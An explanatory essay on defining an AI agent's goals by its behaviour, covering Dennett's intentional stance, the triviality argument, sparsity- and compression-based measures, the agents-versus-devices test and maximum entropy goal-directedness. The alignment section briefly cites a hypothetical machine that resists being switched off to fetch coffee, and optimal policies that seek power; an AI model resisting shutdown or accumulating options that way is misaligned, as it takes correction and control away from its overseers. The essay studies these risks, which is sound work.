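# Defining an AI agent's goals by its behaviour, and what to make of its mistakes

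## What it means to define a goal by behaviour

A behavioural definition of a goal refers only to what a system does, or would do in other circumstances, and not to its internal workings. Under such a definition, a system has a goal when it systematically selects the actions that serve that goal. Philosophers of mind have debated such definitions since at least the early 1970s, using people, animals and chess computers as examples. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, have turned the idea into formulas.

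*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with a block of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. Suppose it walks towards the cheese four times in five, and away from it the fifth time. Anyone watching would probably say that the mouse wants the cheese. One explanation of what makes this true is that some state in the mouse's brain stands for the cheese and steers its legs. Another is that the pattern of walking itself makes it true. The fifth trial breaks that pattern, so anyone who gives the second explanation has to say how many such trials the mouse can have before "it wants the cheese" stops being true.

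### Policies, outcomes and utilities

We can describe the pattern with a few terms from decision theory. An action is something the agent can do at a given point, here a step to the left or right. An outcome is the result of an action, here whether the mouse gets the cheese. A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. This mouse's policy is to go left with probability 0.8 when the cheese is on the left, and right with probability 0.8 when the cheese is on the right. The mouse doesn't need to know the rule. Any system that turns inputs into actions, such as a thermostat, has a policy.

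A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. For the goal of getting the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the policy:

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

A mouse that chose by tossing a coin would have an expected utility of 0. One that always went to the cheese would have 1, and one that always walked away from it would have −1. So the mouse in the example does much better than chance, but not as well as it could.

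The particular numbers are chosen for convenience. If the cheese scores 10 and its absence 5, the mouse gets 9, the coin-tosser 7.5 and the perfect cheese-seeker 10. The ranking is the same, and the mouse is still three fifths of the way from coin-tossing to perfection. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 has no meaning by itself, and that two utility functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences.

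### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known argument for defining goals by a pattern of behaviour comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considers someone who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming the machine is working properly, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player works out the best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expects the computer to make it.

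In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs it ought to have in its position, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if the beliefs were true. By default, the predictor credits it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a mouse can see a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right, we expect it to go right, without needing to know anything about its brain or training. Often the method only narrows the possibilities. In chess, for example, it may reduce dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have anything to recommend them.

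Dennett never required perfect behaviour. One sample prediction in his 1971 paper is that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer thirty-five if asked what seven times five is. The prediction allows for some who mishear the question, refuse to answer it seriously or misspeak.

Three cases are now standard for showing where the stance is useful. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes them from Dennett and compares how much description each system needs as a mechanism and as something with a goal.

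One could say that a stone in flight wants to reach the ground, but one would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, and Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a mechanism, "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes a goal, and neither is much simpler than the other. For a game-playing program, the goal is the simpler description. Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an example. This network can play at a high level even without searching through future moves. To describe it as a mechanism, one would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The network is purely reactive, like the thermostat, so a system doesn't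 have to look ahead to be described as having a goal.

This test excludes things whose behaviour we could predict just as well without ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett's example is the lectern in a lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone knew that already and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. It does add something with an animal, which Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes as a kind of unity. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist who described each of these behaviours would be unlikely to find anything they share that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour. Only someone who thinks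 in terms of goals can see that they are all ways of seeking food.

Dennett argues that goals defined this way don't exist only for observers too limited to predict behaviour from physics. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle. If they never think of a stockbroker as wanting to buy shares, they miss the real fact that countless different finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett's position became stronger between the two papers. His 1971 definition covers systems whose behaviour one *can* explain by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he explicitly declines to add that they really have any. By 1981 he claims that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

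### Two kinds of definition

The behavioural definition adopts Dennett's idea and depends mostly on the word "systematically", as another of his mouse examples shows. An experimenter uses food to train a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned a sequence of bodily movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. We would naturally expect it to take a fifth step instead. Its movements would change but still produce the same result. On the behavioural definition, having the goal consists in this sort of regularity across the situations the mouse meets or might meet.

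Abel and Ho instead treat goals as cognitive states, representations that control behaviour rationally and combine with one another and with knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch. On this view, a desire that never affects behaviour is not a goal, and neither is a habit that persists after it has stopped making sense. Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by letting a rat learn where the water is in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat stops going to the old place with minimal training, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal.

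Abel and Ho treat the rat's change of course as evidence of its goal, which they take to be a separate thing inside the rat. A behaviourist about goals would run the same experiment but define the goal as nothing more than such changes of course, actual and possible.

Representations appeal partly because goals combine more neatly than behaviours do. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the same big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two best routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, whereas combining the goals first and then working out the best route lets it collect all three. Behaviour still has a place in their account. A reward function assigns a number to each experience of a learning agent, and Abel and Ho interpret these numbers as representing preferences over policies.

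The same division appears in work on AI systems. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) distinguish a behavioural approach, which estimates goals by observing what a system does, from a mechanistic one, which looks for them in the system's internal states, for instance by training a classifier on a neural network's activations. The two approaches conflict most over agents that act on false beliefs.

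### Which goal, and how strongly

Someone who asks "Does the mouse want the cheese?" is asking both which goal the mouse has and how strongly its behaviour points to any goal at all. The second question is about what people call goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues use this distinction to set their work apart from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use a system's observed behaviour to infer *which* goal it is optimising. They ask instead *to what extent* the system can be seen as optimising a goal.

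We can know how predictable an agent's behaviour is without knowing which goal fits it best, and the reverse. Suppose that the cheese has always been on the right so far, and that the mouse has always gone right. Its behaviour is perfectly regular, but "get the cheese" and "go right" predict it equally well. Now take a mouse that goes to the cheese on 55 per cent of many thousands of trials. If the candidate goals are seeking the cheese, avoiding it and ignoring it, seeking fits best, but it predicts the mouse's next step barely better than a coin toss. And a mouse that walks away from the cheese four times in five is exactly as predictable as one that walks towards it four times in five. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives these two mice the same score, though one seeks the cheese and the other avoids it.

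The first question also has no natural stopping point. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would chase a replacement, and whether the real goal is to stave off hunger. These goals have different utility functions, but walking to the cheese in one grid is consistent with all of them.

### Why alignment researchers want a definition

Much of the interest in this question goes back to a series of posts by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) examines the "Misspecified Goal argument", which holds that very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will end up working against us. A common example is a machine that resists being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.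 This is a prediction about a situation the machine has not yet met, and it follows only if the machine has a goal in a sense that supports such predictions.

Shah illustrates this sense with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Shah suggests that an agent is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behaviour *in new circumstances* by working out what would best achieve that goal. This criterion is still behavioural, since it doesn't depend on anything inside the programs, but a record of past games would not be enough to apply it.

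The argument for risk depends largely on why it seems apt to attribute a goal to a system. If the only reason is that we know too little about the system to have a better model of it, Shah argues, we should be far less sure of what it would do in extreme situations. The argument has some basis if attributing the goal predicts new behaviour with high accuracy.

Not everything one could write down should count as a goal. Shah thinks "human well-being" should qualify and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but admits to having no theory of where the line falls. The next post in the series adds to the difficulty by showing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of steps the mouse took and 0 to every other sequence makes even a coin-tossing mouse a perfect maximiser. This is the same problem as the lectern, with a utility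 function in place of the beliefs and desires. A common response among alignment researchers is Dennett's, which is to count a goal only where it explains the behaviour better than a mechanical description does. Another is to admit only utility functions that are simple in some sense.

Alignment researchers mostly expect a strongly goal-directed system to take long-term consequences into account, because the dangers that concern them come from long-term plans. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require this, and it applies even to a mouse that never thinks past its next piece of cheese. The usual view is that a system needs some minimum competence, or its behaviour would not reveal a goal at all. Beyond that minimum, a system can have a goal without being able to reach it. A poor chess player is trying to win just as a grandmaster is, and someone who takes the intentional stance towards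 both will attribute the difference in their play to what each believes about the position.

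## Why the definition needs room for mistakes, and what kinds there are

Under the simplest behavioural definition, a system has a goal whenever its policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. This is far too broad, because every policy meets the condition, even that of a mouse that decides by tossing a coin. It also leaves no room for mistakes, because an agent that is already maximising something perfectly can't be making one.

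### The triviality argument

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the argument for an agent whose whole policy we know. Write h for the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and a for its next action. Then define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step. An agent that ever acts differently scores 0 when it does so, and no policy can beat the original one. (If some actions prolong the agent's life, a rival might give up a point now to collect more of them later. We can prevent this by keeping the utility at 0 for good after the first deviation.)

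The mouse in the grid chooses partly by chance, so it needs a slightly different function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives 0 to every action that the policy sometimes takes and −1 to those it never takes. When the cheese is on the left, this mouse sometimes steps left and sometimes right, so both steps get 0. No utility function that favours the cheese would work, because an agent that maximises expected utility never takes the worse of two actions, even one time in five. If having a goal means maximising perfectly, this mouse doesn't want the cheese, though it does perfectly maximise any function that scores its two steps equally.

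A function that rewards only the recorded steps has the same effect. Under such a function, the mouse did exactly what it wanted when it stepped away from the cheese on the fifth trial.

The argument's other premise is that some behaviour has no goal. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that follows a huge table of randomly generated actions. Grace (2021) uses a creature twitching on the ground. If these have no goals but each maximises some utility function, then maximising a utility function isn't enough to have a goal. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds the argument broadly correct but treats the issue as more complex than Shah does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences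 and goals.

Shah was attacking an inference from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that agents whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Some people concluded that any sufficiently intelligent agent must therefore pursue goals in the dangerous sense. The triviality argument blocks that inference, but it also creates a problem for defining goals by behaviour. A mistake is an action that serves the attributed goal worse than another action open to the agent, so if we tailor the utility function to the policy, nothing the agent does can be a mistake. Nor can the function help us predict what the agent will do, since we need the whole policy before we can write the function down.

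### Restricting the utility functions

The obvious reply is to allow fewer utility functions, for example by letting utility depend on outcomes but not on the agent's own actions. Suppose utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. A mouse that always goes left then maximises utility perfectly only if getting the cheese and missing it have the same utility. If we say it prefers either outcome, it makes a mistake on half the trials, assuming the cheese is on each side equally often.

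But a lot depends on what we include in the outcome. If we add the mouse's final position, "be on the left" becomes a goal, and the mouse that always goes left pursues it flawlessly. If we add the paw prints, the outcome contains a trace of every step, and the triviality construction works again.

The restriction also excludes goals that people have. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats goals as preferences over whole histories or, where chance plays a part, over probability distributions on histories. Keeping a promise is such a goal because it depends on what happened earlier and on how things stand now. Similarly, a mouse that likes running laps around three corners seems, judged by where it ends up, to prefer the second corner to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. Its behaviour makes sense once the laps themselves can matter. Shah accepts that the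 von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more informative when outcomes are snapshots of the world, but objects that snapshots can't capture everything we care about and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility function will be limited to them.

Another proposal is to penalise complex goals. A function tailored to a long random table is about as long as the table, so a penalty on length excludes it. But the twitching robot gets through, because "1 for every twitch" is very short. It helps to compare the length of the goal with the length of the behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe a definition of this kind by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Here K stands for the length of the shortest program that specifies something. Leaving out some technical detail, the score of a policy π is:

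g(π) = the largest value, over all utility functions u, of [ K(π′) − K(u) ]

where π′ is the shortest policy that does at least as well at u as π does. The random table scores about 0, because its goal takes as long to specify as its behaviour. So does the twitching robot, because both are short. A policy scores highly when a short goal accounts for behaviour that no short policy could match.

Computing this means searching through all possible utility functions, so it is of little practical use. It also penalises complicated goals. A person might want their children to be happy, their garden to look the way their grandmother's did, and never to owe anybody money. Describing those goals takes a long utility function, and a strong penalty would favour a cruder one and treat the rest of what the person does as error. A separate result shows that simplicity alone can't distinguish an agent's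 goal from the agent's irrationality.

### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera's own proposal replaces length with sparsity, which is easier to work with. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state or move. A reward function is sparse if nearly all of these numbers are zero. "Reach the cheese" is sparse, since only the square with the cheese needs a nonzero number. A function tailored to a whole policy generally needs one at every state.

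They then compare ways of generating a policy at random. One is to pick an arbitrary action for each state. Another is to draw a random reward function, sparse or not, and find a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of two probabilities:

G(π) = P(π, if we draw a reward function first) / P(π, if we pick actions at random)

An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. If drawing a reward function first, and then a policy optimal for it, produced a certain policy once in ten thousand draws, that policy would score about 105. The triviality argument still applies, since every policy is optimal for some reward function, but a policy's score depends on the share of reward functions for which it is optimal.

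Nobody can go through all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies in each of the two ways and train the classifier to tell which is which. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, and 0.5 gives 1, which means the policy is no evidence either way.

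Xu and Rivera note that real agents are never exactly optimal for any interesting reward function, so to leave room for mistakes in the definition, they propose also sampling policies whose expected reward is within some margin of the best. Their toy experiments, however, used exactly optimal policies. They generated 10,000 environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. They computed an optimal policy for half of the environments and picked a random policy for the other half. How often a policy stayed put was the feature that best separated the two groups. Optimal policies stayed put less often and tended to pass through states with more exits. This fits earlier work on power-seeking, in which optimal policies tended to keep their options open.

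The method failed at some related tasks. In these toy environments, the classifiers couldn't reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the distinction the proposal depends on. Optimal policies looked much like random ones in environments with less structure, where each action led to the various states with random probabilities. There, 10,000 random reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one came up between one and three times. Making the rewards sparser didn't help.

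The most relevant result on mistakes comes from a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. Xu and Rivera took policies trained for this job and changed their actions in 70 to 80 of the 500 states, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They seem to have been detecting how often the taxi stayed in the same state, which is only loosely connected to whether it was trying to deliver anyone. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive and warn against giving much weight to any one benchmark. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on maths problems, using a training signal from one, ten or all of the text tokens in each example. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations put the three in the right order, even for models trained on a different set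 of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the sparsely trained models have goals.

Even if the measurements were better, sparsity would be a debatable requirement. A thermostat's goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting is dense, because it gives a number to every state. Xu and Rivera also argue, loosely, that short-sighted policies will score low. If one large immediate reward explains what an agent does in some state, many other policies that take the same action there do equally well, and the chance of drawing this particular policy is small. They see this as an advantage because the AI systems they worry about are far-sighted. But short-sighted agents can surely have goals too, such as a mouse that wants crumbs and always goes for the nearest one.

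### Goals that are missed, missing or impossible

Philosophers of purpose met the problem of failure long before this. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, proposed studying any object from the outside, by looking at the changes it produces in its surroundings and how these relate to the external events that affect it. On this account, purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course. For example, a mouse turns left when the smell of cheese gets stronger on the left.

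The standard objection, which the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959, is that the goal may be absent and so send no signals. If someone takes the cheese away but leaves the smell, the mouse will still go to the corner looking for cheese. Similarly, people look for lost rings that have already gone down the drain.

Part of the answer is to treat the goal as an outcome rather than an object. A utility function assigns a number to the outcome "the mouse gets the cheese" whether or not that outcome ever occurs, and the mouse's behaviour on trials with cheese is evidence of what it is after on the trial without any. The future event also doesn't have to influence the mouse backwards in time, because past experience can guide it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* observes that past experience guides us when we look for misplaced car keys.

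Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, go further and treat the possibility of failure as part of what makes an action goal-directed. They argue that such action is subject to norms. It has to happen when the organism needs it and only then, start and stop at the right moment, and be strong enough but not too strong. They intend this to hold without appeal to beliefs or desires, and one of their main examples is blood clotting. No receptor detects injuries as such, so platelets, the cell fragments that form a clot, respond instead to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a wound exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. Feeding depends on markers too. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, and an animal that ate until they arrived would eat far too much, so it stops partly in response to a stretched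 stomach.

Organisms respond to markers rather than to the things they mark, so they can make two kinds of mistake. The first is responding to a marker when the thing it marks is absent. Platelets do this when a fatty plaque carries the same sequence that marks an injury, and they form a clot that blocks the artery. A mouse does it when it follows a smell to an empty corner. The second is relying on a poor marker when the thing is present. If platelets respond to a variant of the sequence that is a poor sign of injury, the clot forms late or not at all when an injury is real.

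Matthen and Levy (1984) objected to an earlier account of this type, by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. They argued that when an immune system attacks the body's own cells, Nagel would have to say that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, and that it attacks the body's cells by mistake because their markers are indistinguishable from those of an infection. This seems right, but it relies on already knowing the goal from what keeps an organism alive. Someone who had only watched one immune system attack one patient's joints would have no grounds for calling the attack a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, agree that explanations by purpose must allow for error, and they also find the norm in the way an organism maintains itself. A chess program doesn't maintain itself in this way,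 so we have to get its norm from somewhere else, such as the rest of its behaviour.

Impossible goals are harder to attribute. Imagine an inventor who spends thirty years trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Every policy open to the inventor has zero chance of success, so they all have the same expected utility. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a reward function trivial when it ranks all policies equally, and the inventor's goal is trivial in that sense. None of the inventor's actions serves the goal better or worse than doing nothing, so none of them is a mistake, and the results don't distinguish this goal from any other impossible one. To attribute it, we have to ask which actions would serve it if the inventor's beliefs about physics were true. Dennett's version of the intentional stance does this, but it brings beliefs into the definition.

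### Kinds of departure

There are at least six reasons why a mouse that we credit with wanting the cheese might behave as if it didn't. It may slip, turning the wrong way by chance although it knows where the cheese is and can get there. It may lack the ability to reach the cheese, if the ledge it's on is too high to climb. Strictly speaking, this isn't a mistake, since the mouse had no better action available. It may falsely believe that the cheese is in an empty corner, because an experimenter has rubbed cheese on the floor there. Its planning may also be too shallow. For example, it may take a crumb at the entrance even though it has often seen that this makes a gate drop, which shuts it out from the whole block of cheese.

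The mouse may also have changed its goal. Once it has eaten enough, it heads for the nest, and walking away from the cheese is then the right thing to do. Finally, the outcome may be an accident that has little to do with the mouse's goal. Suppose a mouse bolts from a loud noise, bumps into the shelf and knocks the cheese into its own corner. The mouse now has the cheese, but this is no evidence that it wanted the cheese. Accidents can cause bad outcomes too.

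We can often tell these apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Departure | Repeat the trial | Correct the information | Raise the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually goes to the cheese; wrong turns recur on no particular trial | No change | Fewer wrong turns if the cause is inattention, no change if it is a tremor |
| Lack of ability | Falls short again | No change | Tries harder, still falls short |
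| False belief | Goes to the empty corner again while the smell lasts | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the empty corner faster, or checks first if it can |
| Shallow planning | Takes the crumb again | No change, since it has the facts | May think further ahead, if it is able to |
| Change of goal | Goes to the nest again until it is hungry | No change | A bigger cheese makes little difference; a colder room sends it to the nest faster |
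| Accident | Bolts again, but the cheese probably lands elsewhere | Bolts all the same | Ends up with the cheese no more often |

Hill and colleagues describe a natural case of the third column. The worm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms approach these bacteria at first, then learn from experience to avoid the smell. Their response to the smell changes even though the bacteria stay the same, as we would expect if the worms were looking for food all along.

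The tests are less clear-cut in practice. Repeating a trial gives the mouse a chance to learn, so the second trial is never quite the same as the first. Raising the stakes can make an animal careful or make it panic. Some standard noise models predict that serious slips are rarer than minor ones, and others don't.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent may give up. After fifty failed jumps at the ledge, the mouse stops jumping, and it doesn't start again when we repeat the trial, show it the cheese again or put out a bigger piece. On all three tests it looks like a mouse that doesn't care for cheese. To tell the difference, we would have to make the task easier, for instance by adding a ramp, and perhaps let the mouse find out that the ramp works. Barandiaran and Rama count coherent abandonment as one of the proper ways for goal-directed behaviour to end, along with success and persistence,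 so giving up doesn't show that an agent never had the goal.

We learn even less from a bare success rate. The mouse that reaches the cheese four times in five could be missing it the rest of the time for almost any of these reasons. If it misses mainly at the end of a session, it has probably had enough to eat. If it misses when someone has just moved the cheese, it is probably relying on old information. If no one can find a pattern, slips are the natural explanation, and it makes sense to describe them by how often they happen.

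## Mistakes modelled as noise around a goal

To describe slips by their frequency, we need a noise model, an assumption about how often and in what pattern an agent with a given goal departs from the best action. We can then assign a probability to every series of steps the mouse might take if it has the goal, including those with wrong turns, so it doesn't have to behave perfectly for the goal to fit. This lets us check whether the steps it took are more probable if it has the goal than under a rival assumption.

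Two formal criteria model mistakes as noise around a goal. One, from Orseau and colleagues, is the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device that merely reacts to its inputs. The other, from MacDermott and colleagues, is how much better than chance a goal predicts what a system does. They use different noise models, so they tolerate different mistakes.

### Agents and devices

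To describe a system as an agent, an observer names a goal, works out the best action at each step and expects the system to take it most of the time. Orseau and colleagues define "most of the time" with an epsilon-greedy policy, a common choice in reinforcement learning. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions, all equally likely, with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and one of four actions is best, the agent takes the best action nine times in ten and each of the other three about once in thirty.

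The observer doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. This average has a closed formula. Suppose there are T steps, each with n possible actions of which one is best, and the agent took the best one k times. The probability of the whole series is then:

P(actions | goal) = 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, k) × (n − 1)^(T − k) ]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. (If several actions tie for best, each correct step also divides the probability by the number that tie, and n − 1 becomes the number of actions that aren't best.)

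Suppose a mouse makes 20 moves, choosing among four directions each time. If 18 of its moves are the best ones, the probability of that particular series is 1/(21 × 190 × 3²), or about 2.8 in 100,000. If only 5 are the best ones, the probability is 1/(21 × 15,504 × 3¹⁵), or about 2.1 in 10 trillion. A mouse that moved at random would produce any particular series with probability 1/4²⁰, or about 9.1 in 10 trillion.

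So the goal explains the mouse with 18 best moves about 30 million times better than chance does, and it explains the mouse with 5 about four times worse. Five out of 20 is what we would expect from random moves. An agent with ε = 0.75 would match that rate exactly, but the average also includes all the values of ε that fit badly, which is why the goal does worse than chance. The goal becomes the better explanation once the mouse gets nine moves right.

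Oddly, the goal also beats chance by a factor of 15 if the mouse gets every move wrong. This happens because the average includes values of ε close to 1, which describe a mouse that reliably avoids the best action. Allowing only values below 0.75 would prevent this.

Orseau and colleagues tried the criterion in a small grid world where a yellow triangle moves among four coloured balloons, and they considered one goal for each balloon. The rival devices respond only to what is in the square ahead and what their last move was, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. A device, too, may depart from its rule by chance. A device description does well when the triangle behaves consistently in each situation. If the triangle makes the same move on all ten visits to one situation, the probability of those moves is 1 in 286 under the mixture of devices, compared with about 1 in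 a million if moves are random.

Write M_g for the average probability of the triangle's moves over all the goals, and M_d for the average over all the devices. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The experimenters moved the triangle along paths of their own choosing. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description. When two numbers differ by 1, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

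| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns back and goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

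The triangle's 66-step path to the blue balloon was nearly twice as long as it needed to be, yet the odds that the triangle is an agent are almost 100,000 to 1. The odds are only about 940 to 1 for the flawless walk to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy route to it includes many moves that only the goal explains. The longer record also provides more evidence.

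A simple rule describes the wall-follower's path better than a goal of reaching a balloon does. To the suggestion that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, Orseau and colleagues reply that "turn right when there is a wall in front" is a simple rule that needs no intentions. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals compared, so the result doesn't show whether the rule would also describe the path better than a goal to do with walls.

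For the path with the change of mind, the agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, much worse than the device description, because half the journey looked like a string of errors. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. (Switching didn't combine well with the averaging formula, so they used 50 fixed values of ε instead.) The score fell to 30.30. The low probability of switching matters because an observer who allowed switches freely could treat any wrong turn as a brief change of goal.

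Neither description fits the random path well. A model of purely random choice would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both. The criterion has no third category for a system that acts randomly, and it assigns a probability of 0.92 to "device".

These results depend on the short list of goals. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting every possible device and goal by the length of its description, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But a device can then be a program that contains a planner and a goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and this description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. That limits how strong the evidence for "agent" can get, no matter how long we watch. They propose penalising devices for computing time as well. This favours agents, whose planning time is not penalised, so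 they also suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute to a system both a goal and an environment that it believes it is in. They prove that every deterministic behaviour is the *only* best policy for some pair of goal and believed environment, because we can always suppose the system believes that any other action would permanently end its chance of success. This is the triviality argument again, with beliefs in place of the tailored utility function. They name the Bayesian test of agents against devices as an approach that has to overcome this problem. The problem doesn't affect the balloon experiments, where the environment is known and there are four goals, but it affects any version of the test that lets goals and beliefs vary freely.

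McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever help to explain a real agent. They suspect the remedy is bounded rationality, where a policy only has to be the best that a system with certain limits, such as limited memory, could follow. Random behaviour then needn't involve mistakes. In a classic puzzle, a driver who can't remember whether they have already passed an exit does best to choose at random at each one.

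### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance instead of with devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how well someone could predict the mouse's choices from its goal and its level of success alone.

The calculation starts with every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, one takes the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) A policy like this assumes nothing about the mouse except that it pursues the goal with this much success. Since poor levels of success count as well as good ones, the measure doesn't assume that only perfect agents have goals. One then finds the member of this set that best predicts the actual policy, and subtracts the accuracy of pure guessing:

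MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, π is the mouse's policy, π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the goal, and D is a decision with n options. The sum is over all decisions, and the expectation is over what happens when the mouse follows π.

For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies are Boltzmann policies:

π′(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, s])

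The sum in the denominator is over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how steeply an action's probability falls as its utility decreases. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. A negative β describes a mouse that prefers whatever serves the goal worst. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a justification for the formula other than maximum entropy, citing models inspired by thermodynamics in which an agent spends energy on finding out which choice is best. It also warns that the formula is only one plausible model of noisy choice. In random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, the agent always picks the option that seems best, but how good each option seems varies by chance.

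We can now score the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With utilities of +1 and −1, the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 2, about 0.69, also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so it predicts the mouse as well as possible. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

For a guesser who gives each direction a probability of one half, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69. The figure can also be read as evidence of the mouse's goal. Each trial typically raises the odds that the mouse is after the cheese, rather than choosing at random, by a factor of about 1.2, and twenty trials typically raise them by a factor of nearly 50.

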